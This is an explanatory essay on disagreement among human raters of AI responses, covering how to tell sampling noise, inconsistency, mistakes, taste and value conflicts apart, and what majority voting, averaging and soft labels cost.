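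Their counts can be used to estimate what a forced choice between two responses would have hidden. If each person had seen only two of the three responses, picked at random, they would have accepted both 41 percent of the time and neither 11 percent of the time. They would have accepted one and rejected the other only 48 percent of the time. A 2-to-2 vote on such a pair might therefore come from four people who would accept either response.

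The paper's main result is less informative. On 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79 percent, at least two responses were each accepted by most of the people who judged them, and Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner discards this hidden consensus. But participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority acceptance. Chua and colleagues found no link between how many responses people accepted and how often they sided with the majority, but random acceptance would produce no link either. The study therefore gives little evidence that people agree on which answers are acceptable, though it is good evidence that they often accept several.

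A person can also accept both responses while strongly preferring one. The acceptability question is most useful for helping a developer judge how much is at stake. If nearly everyone accepts both responses, the model can give either without failing anyone badly.

### Matching the response to the cause

The right response to a split depends on what caused it.

| Cause | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
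| Sampling noise | Collect more votes or pool similar pairs | A 3-to-1 vote on the necklace responses |
| Unstable answers | Improve the question | The noncommittal reply about Kanye West |
| Mistakes | Correct them | The claim about vitamin D and bone fractures |
| Taste in style | Let users choose | Cocktail recipes with or without an introduction |
| Conflict of values | Use a collective procedure that can be justified to those affected | Ethnic privileges in Malaysia |

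More votes would show whether the necklace pair really divides people, but they would not help with the reply about Kanye West, which one person scored inconsistently. For that reply, a researcher could ask separately whether it is balanced and whether it is evasive. Offering "no preference" as an answer would also help. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to surveys changes the results dramatically.

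Correcting mistakes assumes there is a right answer. Kraus and Kroll sort tasks by how far this assumption holds. It holds best for tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where a dissenting answer is probably wrong, and least for tasks such as identifying sexist language, which draw on people's own beliefs and experience. They recommend practice rounds and short sessions to reduce mistakes in both kinds of task, and a small pilot to see whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreements.

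Disagreements about style are the easiest to accommodate. Xu and colleagues describe a MultiPref prompt asking for five blue cocktails. One response starts with the first recipe, and the other opens by saying that blue cocktails are fun to make. Annotators disagreed about which was better. A setting for brief or chatty replies would satisfy both sides, and the developer would not need to know how many people prefer each style.

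A choice of settings cannot resolve a dispute over a rule that binds everyone. In a 2024 survey that Chua and colleagues cite, 49 percent of young Malaysians supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples), and 48 percent wanted equal treatment regardless of race and religion. A chatbot can explain both positions, but a moderation system must apply one policy when it decides whether a post on the subject stays up, and a precise estimate of the split would not determine which policy to apply. Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissents.

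Sorensen and colleagues describe a more formal procedure. A developer selects a "jury" of people, estimates how much each would benefit from an outcome, and combines the benefits with a welfare function such as

w = [(1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

where uᵢ is person i's benefit, n is the number of people, and α sets how much inequality matters. With α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. As α grows, it approaches the benefit of the worst-off person. Suppose one policy gives nine people a benefit of 10 and the tenth a benefit of 1, and another gives all ten people 8. The first policy wins on the average, by 9.1 to 8. At α = 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the second wins narrowly, by 8 to 7.9, and for higher values it wins easily.

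Soft labels cannot determine α. They also cannot measure the benefits, because votes do not record how much people gain or lose. A developer who uses such a procedure has to justify which jury they choose and how much weight they give to the worst off.

### The costs of getting it wrong

A developer can mistake noise for pluralism or the reverse. The table uses the decided and undecided populations from earlier, with a long and a short response in place of A and B. It gives the share of users who would receive the response they would have chosen.

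| Policy | 70% always want long, 30% always want short | Everyone chooses long 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the long response | 70% | 70% |
| Give the long response 70% of the time, at random | 58% | 58% |
| Let users set a default length | 100% | 70% |

Choosing responses at random to match the split does worse than always giving the long response, whether each person's preference wavers or people have stable but different tastes. The added variation benefits nobody if everyone wavers. If tastes are stable, a model that treats the minority's taste as noise never gives them the response they want. Matching the split gives it to them 30 percent of the time, but a setting for response length would serve them far better.

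Mistaking noise for pluralism can be dangerous when safety is at stake. Suppose 95 percent of votes favour refusing to explain how to override a reactor's safety controls, and the other 5 percent come from misreadings. A model that matched the votes would comply with one request in 20, and someone who asked 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting the instructions. Complying would be unacceptable even if 5 percent of people sincerely supported it, so the answers have to be limited to reasonable ones before a model matches any proportions.

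Discarding disagreement can also make a system less safe. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite models that labelled posts in African American English as toxic too often, and others that failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. They blame such failures partly on majority voting, which discards the judgments of people who may understand a post best. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an argument that the majority may be systematically wrong when few annotators belong to the group a statement targets.

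Ali and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence on the effect of discarding disagreement. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every one. Majority voting reduced it by 0.158, about a third less, and training only on responses where all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. They conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but the methods also used different amounts of data. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the 1,761 responses, so the full-agreement version trained on only about 260 responses, while the version that kept everything trained on 5,475 ratings. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both produce one label per response. Averaging's advantage suggests that the majority label loses useful information, such as how strongly the other raters objected.

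Soft labels may not protect a minority either. Suppose a tenth of annotators belong to a group that a comment threatens in coded language, and only they recognise the threat. With five annotators, the majority would call the comment harmless 99 percent of the time. A model trained on soft labels would learn that about 10 percent of people object, which is accurate, but a system that removes comments only when more than 50 percent object would still leave this one up. The same 10 percent could come from careless clicks on a harmless comment. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to go back to the objectors and ask what they had noticed. The researcher would then have to decide how much weight to give their knowledge.
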